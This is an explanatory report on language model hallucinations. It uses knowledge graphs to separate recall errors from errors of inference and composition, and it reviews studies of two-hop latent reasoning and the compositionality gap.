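# Language model hallucinations beyond memorised facts: errors of inference, composition and generalisation, and how knowledge graphs can isolate them

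## Which hallucinations are not failures to recall a stated fact

In research on language models, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

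Many hallucinations are failures to recall a fact that the training data stated explicitly. Others concern things the data never stated. A model may correctly name a woman's employer and the employer's home city, but give the wrong city when a user asks in a single question where her employer is based. It may also state a birthday for someone whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data. Better memorisation would not prevent the birthday error, and it is far from obvious that it would help with the city.

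A language model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages that usually follow. Developers first fine-tune the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, fitted to people's preferences between answers, scores the first model's responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

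Language models learn facts mostly during pretraining, as a by-product of learning to predict text. Training on the sentence "Ada works for Birk" shifts many parameters slightly, which makes "Birk" a somewhat more probable continuation of "Ada works for". It does not store the sentence in a slot that the model can later read. Pretraining also does not check whether sentences are true. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained on a corpus with no false sentences should be expected to produce false ones. They argue that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and that for some facts, such as birthdays, the data contain no pattern that would help with either.

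Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five large conferences and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. The rest of this report relies on that distinction, so it does not count the answer "I don't know" as a hallucination, even if it is unhelpful.

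### Facts as triples

Sorting errors by what the training data contained requires a unit for counting facts. The usual one is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Ada, employer, Birk). Triples form a network because the object of one can be the subject of another. For example, (Ada, employer, Birk) and (Birk, based in, Lund) make a path from Ada to Lund. Such a network is called a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. Wikidata is a well-known public knowledge graph maintained by volunteers.

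Knowledge graphs are always incomplete, and a missing edge can be interpreted in two ways. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a tourism graph with no flight recorded between the Chilean cities of Arica and Viña del Mar. Under the closed world assumption, whatever the graph does not contain or imply is false, so there is no such flight. Under the open world assumption, the flight may or may not exist. The open world assumption is the right one for training data, since Ada may have a favourite dish even if no document mentions it.

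### The experiment that drew the line

It is very hard to establish what a model trained on ordinary web text has been exposed to. A wrong answer can mean that the fact was missing from the data, that it was present but the model did not retain it, or that the model learned a falsehood from the data. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch only on knowledge graph triples.

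They took triples from Google's knowledge graph, put a marker before each subject, relation and object, and joined about twenty triples to fill each 256-token window. They then trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters on this text, using ordinary next-token prediction. The data sets ranged from about 6.5 million triples to more than 550 million. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and had it complete the object. An answer counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair in the training set. They also held out 19,311 triples for testing, about subjects that appeared in none of the training sets.

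Even on the smallest data set, the largest and longest-trained model made errors on about 5% of the triples it had seen. Part of this came from sampling. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the error rate fell to about 1.5%. But for a relation with several right objects, such as a paper's authors, the model then produced fewer of them. On the unseen subjects, models of every size had an error rate of at least 50%.

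Some of the other results run against what is usual for text. For a given model size and number of passes over the data, more triples meant a higher error rate, since every triple is a separate fact to memorise and occurs only once per pass. Coming close to the lowest rate that a model of given size could reach took twenty or more passes, where developers of ordinary language models make one or a few. The same long training eventually made answers about unseen subjects worse. Getting down to 5% also required a model about ten times larger than the accepted recipe prescribed for that amount of data. (Hron and colleagues trained hallucination detectors as well, and found that the larger the model, the harder its remaining errors were to catch.)

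The 5% measures only failed recall, because the training data contained the right answer and no wrong ones, and the model was trained on that answer up to 200 times. The 50% combines errors on facts that could be inferred with errors on facts that have to be memorised. Hron and colleagues mention dates of birth and the names of an album's tracks as facts that have to be memorised, and a model could not infer the track list of an unseen album. Where the models answered correctly about unseen facts, they presumably relied on regularities, such as relations that have the same object for most subjects.

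The experiment deliberately leaves out the case in between, a fact that the data imply but never state. A person's age can be deduced from the date of birth, so if one of these triples had gone into training and the other into the test, a model that deduced the age correctly might have been marked as hallucinating. Hron and colleagues therefore kept all triples about a subject on the same side of the split. This does not exclude every deduction, since a held-out triple naming Ada's mother could still follow from a training triple naming the mother's child. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only failures to remember something that appeared verbatim in the training data, and that some of their conclusions may not carry over to other hallucinations. They also could not rule out that much larger models would do markedly better on unseen data.

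### Where the right answer lies

That caveat marks where recall ends, and a little notation is enough to describe what lies beyond it. Let T be the set of triples that the training data state. Let R be a set of rules in IF–THEN form, such as these:

- IF (x, employer, y) and (y, based in, z) THEN (x, employer's city, z)
- IF (x, mother, y) THEN (y, child, x)
- IF (x, birth year, b) THEN (x, age reached in year n, n − b)

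Hogan and colleagues use the term materialisation for applying every rule in R to T wherever its IF part fits, adding the conclusions, and repeating until nothing new appears. The result is the closure Cl(T), the smallest set that contains T and to which no rule in R can add anything. Every triple is in T, in Cl(T) but not in T, or outside Cl(T).

The division sorts questions of the form (subject, relation, ?) by where the right answer lies. (The location of the model's wrong answer cannot be used, because if T is true and the rules are sound, false answers always lie outside Cl(T).) If the right answer is in T, a wrong answer is a recall error. If the right answer is in Cl(T) but not in T, the fact is derivable, and a wrong answer is an inference error, provided the model correctly answers direct questions about the facts from which the right answer follows. Suppose a model has wrongly learned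 that Birk is based in Malmö and answers "Malmö" when a user asks for the city of Ada's employer. It has combined its facts correctly, so this is a recall error. A test without the direct questions cannot distinguish recall errors from inference errors. If Cl(T) contains no answer, the fact is undetermined, and any definite reply is a guess, even if it happens to be true.

The table applies this to an invented example. The training data state that Ada's employer is Birk, Birk is based in Lund, Ada's mother is Cleo and Ada's birth year is 1980. They never mention her favourite dish. The tester made up the name "Dora Quill".

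| Question | Right answer | Where it lies | What an error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ada's employer? | Birk | in T | recall error |
| In which city is Ada's employer based? | Lund | in Cl(T), from two triples | inference error (composition) |
| Who is a child of Cleo? | Ada | in Cl(T), by reversal | inference error |
| How old did Ada turn in 2020? | 40 | in Cl(T), by subtraction | inference error |
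| What is Ada's favourite dish? | not known | outside Cl(T) | guess about an undetermined fact |
| Where does Dora Quill work? | no such person | outside Cl(T), no such entity | invention about a non-existent entity |

The question about the city is a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining two triples. Birk is the bridge entity that links them, and the question does not name it. An inference error on such a chain is a composition error. Reversal and subtraction each start from one stated fact, so a model can fail at them even if it has no trouble combining facts.

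Much depends on the choice of R. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey, illustrates deduction with a case much like Ada's, in which a rule might deduce that Alice works in New York because she works at XYZ Corp and XYZ Corp is located in New York. The conclusion is probably true, but the rule is unsafe because companies have branch offices. The first rule in the list above avoids this problem because it derives only the location of the employer's seat. The survey contrasts deduction with induction, which infers a general pattern from particular cases. Such patterns do not belong in R. If most of Birk's staff live in Lund, (Ada, lives in, Lund) is likely but still undetermined, and a model that asserts it has applied a false association, a link learned from facts that tend to occur together. False associations can cause errors in any row of the table, since the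 table sorts questions and not causes of error. A strong enough association can override even a fact that the data state outright.

Keeping R short also helps ensure that a computer can list the whole closure. Hogan and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always decide whether one graph follows from another if the graphs can use the full range of features in the Web Ontology Language, the common standard for stating what relations mean. A few simple rules over a fixed graph and a limited span of years avoid this problem.

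T contains no answer to the question about Ada's dish or to the one in the last row of the table, about Dora Quill's workplace. But Ada presumably likes some dish, while the question about Dora Quill rests on a false assumption, which a good answer would point out. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta's research group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist but which a model describes anyway. Invented names are useful to testers because they should be missing from every developer's training data. It is hard to find a real fact that is missing from all of it, because different developers train on different data.

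Falsehoods that a model repeats from its training data fall outside the subject. Kalai and colleagues note that real corpora contain errors and half-truths, and a model that repeats one has faithfully reproduced a false answer that is in T. Outdated facts are excluded too. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose data end in September 2023 and which still names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. They explicitly class this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. A false conclusion that a model draws correctly from a false sentence in its data is also excluded, since the remedy in all these cases is to correct the data.

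### Other ways of cutting the field

There are many published taxonomies of hallucination, and the best known do not separate stated facts from derivable ones. *HACK* (2025) summarises the dimensions used in earlier work, including properties of the fact, properties of the context, staleness of the information and the task. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) treats two distinctions as fundamental: intrinsic versus extrinsic, and factuality versus faithfulness.

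The older pair comes from tasks in which a system works from a source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved but the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination can't be confirmed or refuted from the source, and it may well be true. The questions about Ada come with no source text, so by these definitions every error in the table would be extrinsic.

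Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the training data. This comes closest to the division used here, but it does not specify how much reasoning is needed to check consistency. If a model gives the wrong city for Ada's employer, the inconsistency appears only when two triples are combined. A formula in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, classes a statement as a factual hallucination, even if true, when it does not follow from any training instance. Taken literally, this condition applies to each instance separately. If one document gives Ada's employer and another gives Birk's city, neither alone implies "Lund", so the correct answer would count as a hallucination. Cl(T) avoids this because the rules apply to all the triples together.

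Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the output's own logic. Naming Edison as the inventor of the telephone is a factual contradiction, as is giving the wrong employer or the wrong city for Ada, so this category includes both recall and inference errors. The scheme places reasoning errors under faithfulness, using the example of a model that writes 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. A reasoning mistake therefore counts as an error of logic only if the model writes out its steps, because otherwise only the false answer is visible.

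*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of models for detecting hallucinations, uses eleven types of hallucination. Two of them, factual recall error and factual inference error, are the closest match in wording to the distinction in this section, but also the most misleading. A factual recall error is a single wrong atomic fact. A factual inference error involves several facts and typically confuses periods, people or events, drops a condition, or puts cause and effect in the wrong order. Annotators choose between the two by looking only at the output, not at what the model had learned. Under HAD, "Ada's employer is based in Malmö" would count as a recall error because it gets one relation wrong, even if the model knew both of the facts behind the right answer. The reverse mismatch also occurs. HAD's example of a recall error is the answer "Barcelona" to a question about where Messi is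 playing now, which many older documents would support.

Even as HAD defines them, factual recall errors and factual inference errors are hard to recognise. The 14-billion-parameter detector was 83.05% accurate over all types, but its F1 score was only 35.90 out of 100 on recall errors and 26.87 on inference errors. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. These two scores are rough because they rest on 66 and 54 test cases, respectively. Xu and colleagues report that the detector mostly labelled such errors as correct text and often confused the two types, and they attribute the failures mainly to missing background knowledge.

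In machine learning, "inference" also commonly means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts causes of hallucination into data-related, training-related and inference-related ones. The last group includes decoding settings and ambiguous prompts, and is not specifically about drawing conclusions.

### Blurred borders

The definitions assume that one can tell whether the data state a fact. This is easy with triples, but prose needs a convention. Here a fact counts as stated whatever the wording, so "Ada works for Birk" and "Ada is employed at Birk" both state (Ada, employer, Birk). The table treats "Ada is Cleo's child" as derived from "Cleo is Ada's mother", even though the two sentences look like paraphrases, because their triples have different relations, with subject and object exchanged. A human reader would hardly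 notice an inference step there, but a language model may need one. The convention allows for that possibility, which has to be tested by experiment.

A model may also answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another. Kim and colleagues use this to classify errors. They put each question to a model in up to 30 equivalent wordings, varying the instructions and sampling settings but adding no hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. The labels settled after about ten wordings, although a further wording can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse.

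This test divides errors differently from T and Cl(T). If rewording the question corrects a recall error, the model had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. If no wording helps, the fact may have been absent from the data, or present but badly learned. Kim and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so one needs the data to tell them apart. Because wording can affect recall, whether a model "knows" a fact, in the condition for inference errors, should not depend on a single phrasing. A tester who asks for Ada's employer in one unlucky wording may mistake a genuine composition error for a failure of recall.

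Derivable facts are difficult to study in real text because somebody has often written the conclusion down. If a local newspaper once mentioned that Ada's employer is a Lund company, "Lund" is in T, not just in Cl(T), and a correct answer no longer shows that the model combined facts.

Errors about facts stated only once are hard to classify as either failed recall or guessing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from anything else in the data. It shows that a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities will hallucinate such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in training. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive prompts and may decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a base model should be expected to get at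 least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses the share of one-off facts to estimate how many facts are missing from the data, just as naturalists estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. The theorem is therefore about undetermined facts, whereas the one-off facts are in T, so a mistake about one of them is formally a recall error. But the models of Hron and colleagues needed twenty or more passes over a triple that occurred once per pass, so seeing a birthday a single time may leave a model hardly better off than never seeing it.

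## How often models fail to combine two facts they know

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of how often models make composition errors on two-hop questions, the compositionality gap. It is a conditional probability:

gap = P(two-hop answer wrong | both one-hop answers right)

The condition keeps recall errors out of the count. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 two-hop questions to a model, along with the two one-hop questions behind each of them, and gets these results:

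| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both one-hop answers right | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| At least one one-hop answer wrong | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The gap is 180/600, or 30%. The model answers 54% of all the two-hop questions incorrectly, but in two thirds of those errors it lacked at least one of the facts.

Some published ratios look like the gap but have a different denominator. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) reports that up to 18% of wrong two-hop answers are compositional failures. In the example, that ratio is 180/540, or 33%. If the model learned more single facts but combined them no better than before, its gap would stay the same and this ratio would rise.

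### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models of several sizes on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models often failed on a two-hop question after answering both of its one-hop questions correctly. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* still cites that work for the view that larger models alone will not solve the problem, though newer measurements show that size helps.

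*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on 18 two-step tasks. Many are factual, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Others require no facts about the world, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten examples that showed only the input and the final answer, so an ordinary model had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. In cases where the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 could do each step separately, it still failed the combined task 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task.

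They compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks. The gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, another open family. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version of Llama 3 was no better than the 70-billion one.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same generation that answers directly. The difference was larger between OpenAI's models, with a gap of 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. The researchers are reluctant to explain that drop, because OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works and both models can use external tools.

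In all these figures, a fact counts as known if the model answers a one-hop question about it correctly once. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) object in *Composition Collapse* that a model may get a fact right once and wrong the next time. They count a question only if the model correctly answers every paraphrase of every fact involved, and also answers each sub-question correctly on its own. The paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that the usual check would have kept. It lowered the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable knowledge explains some of the measured gap but not most of it.

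Three of their models passed the paraphrase checks about equally often, at 88% to 90%, but failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the simplest questions. Training after pretraining may therefore strongly affect how well a model combines facts, even if it hardly changes which facts the model knows. But these failure rates come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions. The questions also asked which of two events came first, so the model had to compare two dates rather than pass through a bridge entity.

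### Invented facts

When a test uses real facts, somebody may already have written the conclusion down, as described earlier. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by making the facts up. They generated 693 chains of two facts, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay's city of birth is Showing, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them.

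For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question. One version of the answer spelled out the steps and another gave only the city, so the models had many examples of how to answer such questions. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Every question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than a particular sentence.

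The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions if they could write out their reasoning (chain of thought), stating that Russ's spouse is Hay before naming Hay's city of birth. When they had to name the city immediately, all four were at chance level. An immediate answer requires latent reasoning, in which the network must find and use the bridge entity without writing anything down. The researchers could also check the probabilities for the two open-weight models, and the right city was no more probable than a city shuffled in from another question. The facts and the models were the same in both conditions, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failure. Two attempts to fix it by intervening inside the network also failed.

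The models did better in some easier settings. When both facts of a chain were in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions directly. Its accuracy fell when facts about three other chains separated the two, and returned to chance when there were ten. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a shared document lets the model learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", without using Hay. Llama also got some answers right without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with ten irrelevant chains.

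The most informative variant combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator. Across 17 such data sets, the models knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing any steps. This is clear evidence that latent composition happens, but the score is poor. If the models knew both facts for about 65% of the questions, they combined them correctly in at most about 31% of those cases (20/65), so the gap is about 69% or more.

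The researchers do not know why one real fact makes such a difference. An earlier version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), stated more bluntly in its subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn" A→C. The later version warns that a success can be spurious, because the model may have memorised the two-hop answer or seen the two facts side by side. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a data set that excludes questions open to this problem. The later version also warns that a failure may come from the artificial set-up, since fine-tuning a model on a few hundred invented facts is quite unlike how it learned the rest of what it knows.

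Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models from several developers on real facts. They counted only questions for which a model knew both facts and which it could not answer with part of the question missing. The models still did better when they wrote out their steps, although the difference may be shrinking as models grow. Without written steps, many of the models scored zero in most categories of question.

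Two later experiments make it harder to attribute the failures to fine-tuning alone. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes models that learned facts about 100,000 individuals and were then asked questions such as when a person's friend has their birthday. For a held-out group of individuals, the models almost never answered the combined question correctly, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

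*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can combine two facts when both are in the prompt, so that they don't have to recall either. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, though a few of the largest reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. The same models scored over 99% when the question needed only one of the sentences.

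### Frontier models that have to answer at once

Much stronger models can do better. A test from January 2026 uses chains of real but almost unrelated facts. Each chain begins with a question whose answer is a number, such as somebody's age at death or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies something else, such as the element with that atomic number or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus that number. A model is unlikely to do well by memorising the combined answers, and always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The test also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which occur so often that a model may treat them as another name for the person.

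Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right without writing out intermediate steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four hops every model was at or near chance. Results generally improved with newer models, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens contain no information about the answer, but the network processes every token, so they give it more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions, while Opus 4 fell from 31% to 17% on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

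These percentages cover all the questions, not just those for which the model knew the single facts, so they are not compositionality gaps. Only Opus 4.5 was also asked the single hops separately. It got 99.7% of them right, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing. For the other models, one can calculate a lower limit on the gap by assuming how often they knew both facts. If Gemini 3 Pro knew all the facts, its gap on two-hop questions was 40%. If it knew both facts for only 90% of the questions, it combined them correctly in at most 60/90 of those, so the gap was at least 33%. GPT-4's gap would have been at least 80% even if it had known both facts for only half the questions.

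Gemini's score is also uncertain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. The tester had to start the reply for the model, limit it to 20 tokens and mark it wrong if any reasoning came back. The model may still have done some hidden reasoning, in which case 60% is too high. This is less likely because Gemini did no better than chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped. The unusual format could also have made the score too low.

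Results also depend on which facts are tested. On a version of the test restricted to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Adding a final step can also sharply reduce accuracy. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of questions correctly when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death, but only 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a total. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 89% to 36%.

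### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved far better at latent composition than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 handwritten prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each, Astra scored at least as high as Sol on every one. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

One series of prompts shows where Astra can no longer combine facts. In the shortest, Astra must identify the inventor who gave his name to Belgrade's international airport, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer prompts replace "Belgrade" with a description that Astra has to work out first.

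| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, as the question has it | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Nobody asked for the single facts separately, so these are not gaps either. A model this strong very likely knows where Einstein was born, though, so the fall from 62% to 20% is probably a failure to combine facts rather than to recall one. Across all the prompts, Astra seemed to reach its limit at about four or five hops if at least one fact was fairly obscure, and Sol at two or three. The prompts were few and hand-picked, so these limits are rough.

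*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, done without a written chain of thought ("no-CoT"). Astra got all 1,000 questions right, and the earlier GPT-5.5 got 63%. The task's name suggests that the prompt contains the facts, in which case it tests chaining without recall. Opus 4.5 also did much better when given tables of all the possible facts and several repetitions of the question, solving every two-hop and three-hop chain and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So for strong models, much of the difficulty seems to lie in recalling facts from memory partway through a chain.

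### What the wrong answers look like

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-hop chains about very well-known things, such as the Eiffel Tower, France and Paris. Three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters together answered 119 of the 120 single-hop questions correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. The gap, meaning the share of chains where a model knew both facts but failed to combine them, is 40% for Qwen3-1.7B and 45% for Gemma-3-1B. Llama-3.2-1B missed one single-hop question, so its gap is 37% if it also missed that chain's combined question and 42% if it didn't. A second wording of the combined questions raised Qwen's score from 12 to 14 and lowered Llama's from 12 to 11, so a gap measured with one wording is only approximate.

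The typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country would say "Denmark". In Ada's case, the equivalent would be to answer "Birk" when the question asks for a city. Such an answer suggests that the model completed the first hop but not the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies of network internals that fit this explanation. They found that a model often identifies the bridge entity but does not use it in its later layers.

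A reader will easily notice that Denmark is not a capital, but a wrong city for Ada's employer is much harder to spot, and the answer alone does not show which hop went wrong. The format of a test also affects which mistakes can appear. When Balesni and colleagues tested the open-weight models without written steps, they let them choose only from the possible final answers, so a model that got only as far as Hay still had to name a city.

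### Right answers from models that miss a step

A model can also answer correctly without knowing both facts, as it did on 40 questions in the opening example. Meng and colleagues studied this with questions about pairs of documents, so the facts came from the prompt and not from memory. For one question, the model must name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says that she became chief of protocol. The researchers removed every question that the tested models could answer without both documents.

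When Google's Gemma-3-27B correctly answered a two-hop question in English, with both documents in English, it got the first sub-question wrong and the second right 7% of the time. With at least one document in another language, the share rose to 12% for English questions and 33% for Chinese ones. For example, the model correctly names the position held by the person who played a part, but cannot correctly say who that person was.

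The model apparently used the information about the actress even though it could not state it when asked directly, so these correct answers do not seem to be lucky guesses. When Meng and colleagues removed words from the prompt to measure how much each contributed to the right answer, the document about the bridge entity accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. Adding other documents on similar topics also made the model much worse at these questions.

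When a model answers from memory, it can get a two-hop question right while getting one of the underlying one-hop questions wrong, for example because it memorised the two-hop answer whole. The compositionality gap excludes these cases because it counts only questions for which the model answers both one-hop questions correctly. Plain accuracy counts them as successes, so it can overstate how well the model combines facts.

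## Why combining facts fails inside the network

To answer a two-hop question without writing out the steps, a model has to look up two facts, one after the other, in a single pass through its layers. A transformer turns each token of the question into a list of numbers called an embedding. A fixed stack of layers then revises the list at each position, and each layer's output at a position is called a hidden state. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions. The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

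Each layer normally has its own parameters, and information moves only upwards through the stack. A model that finds Birk in layer 10 of 32 therefore has to find Birk's city in layers 11 to 32. If only the lower layers can retrieve Lund as Birk's city, the model will fail, even though it can easily answer a direct question about where Birk is based.

### From the bridge entity to the answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, observed this sequence in six Llama and Pythia models that had learned their facts from ordinary text. For prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied hidden states into a separate prompt that made the model describe the entity each state encoded. John Lennon appeared in the early layers, at the word "Imagine", and Yoko Ono only in later layers, at the end of the prompt. The researchers could read out the bridge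 entity in 41% to 78% of cases, including many where the model answered wrongly.

They then took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier one and ran the model from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. These percentages are high partly because a question counted as corrected if any of the many pairs of layers worked. Even so, the network often contained the second fact, but the model had reached the bridge entity too late to use that fact.

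An experiment by Wang, Yue and colleagues helps explain why the upper layers would lack a fact that the lower layers have. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), they trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. The training data contained all the single facts and a sample of the two-hop questions. After about 14,000 steps, the model had memorised its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions right. After around 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

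Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the network has to store. Suppose the data contain N single facts and 7.2N two-hop answers. A network that memorises everything has to store 8.2N items. A network that combines facts stores at most 2N, because it needs one copy of each fact in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second. Training with a penalty on large parameters slowly favours the solution that stores less. But if no training question uses a fact as its second hop, training doesn't push the network to store that fact in the upper layers. Two-hop accuracy on facts that the model had seen only singly was still zero after two million steps.

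Results on a comparison task support this explanation. Models that learned to compare two entities' attributes, such as their ages, could do so even with facts they had seen only in isolation. The network can look up both facts in parallel in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of them.

### Four groups of two-hop questions

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined which of the two facts causes the failure. Their artificial graph has 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts, all of which appear in the training data. The training data also include 273,600 two-hop questions, built from only 95% of the facts. Here, a fact is "composed" if it belongs to that 95%, so that the model can practise combining it with others, and "isolated" if the model sees it only alone.

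Test questions then fall into four groups, as in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). I (in-distribution) marks a composed fact and O (out-of-distribution) marks an isolated one. None of the test questions appears in the training data. The last column of the table is for a modified network, explained later.

| Group | First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
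| II | composed | composed | 100% | 100% |
| OI | isolated | composed | over 80% | 97% |
| IO | composed | isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| OO | isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model learned the II questions first and the OI questions much later, but it never learned the IO or OO questions in 3.5 million training steps. For example, if some training questions use the fact (Ada, employer, Birk) but none use (Birk, based in, Lund), the model will fail to give the city of Ada's employer. If some use the fact about Birk but none use the fact about Ada, the model will probably succeed.

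### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues first converted the hidden states of every layer into token probabilities to locate where one hop ends and the next begins. By layer 5 of 8, the position of the first relation clearly encodes the bridge entity. Above layer 5, the final answer becomes increasingly probable at the position of the second relation.

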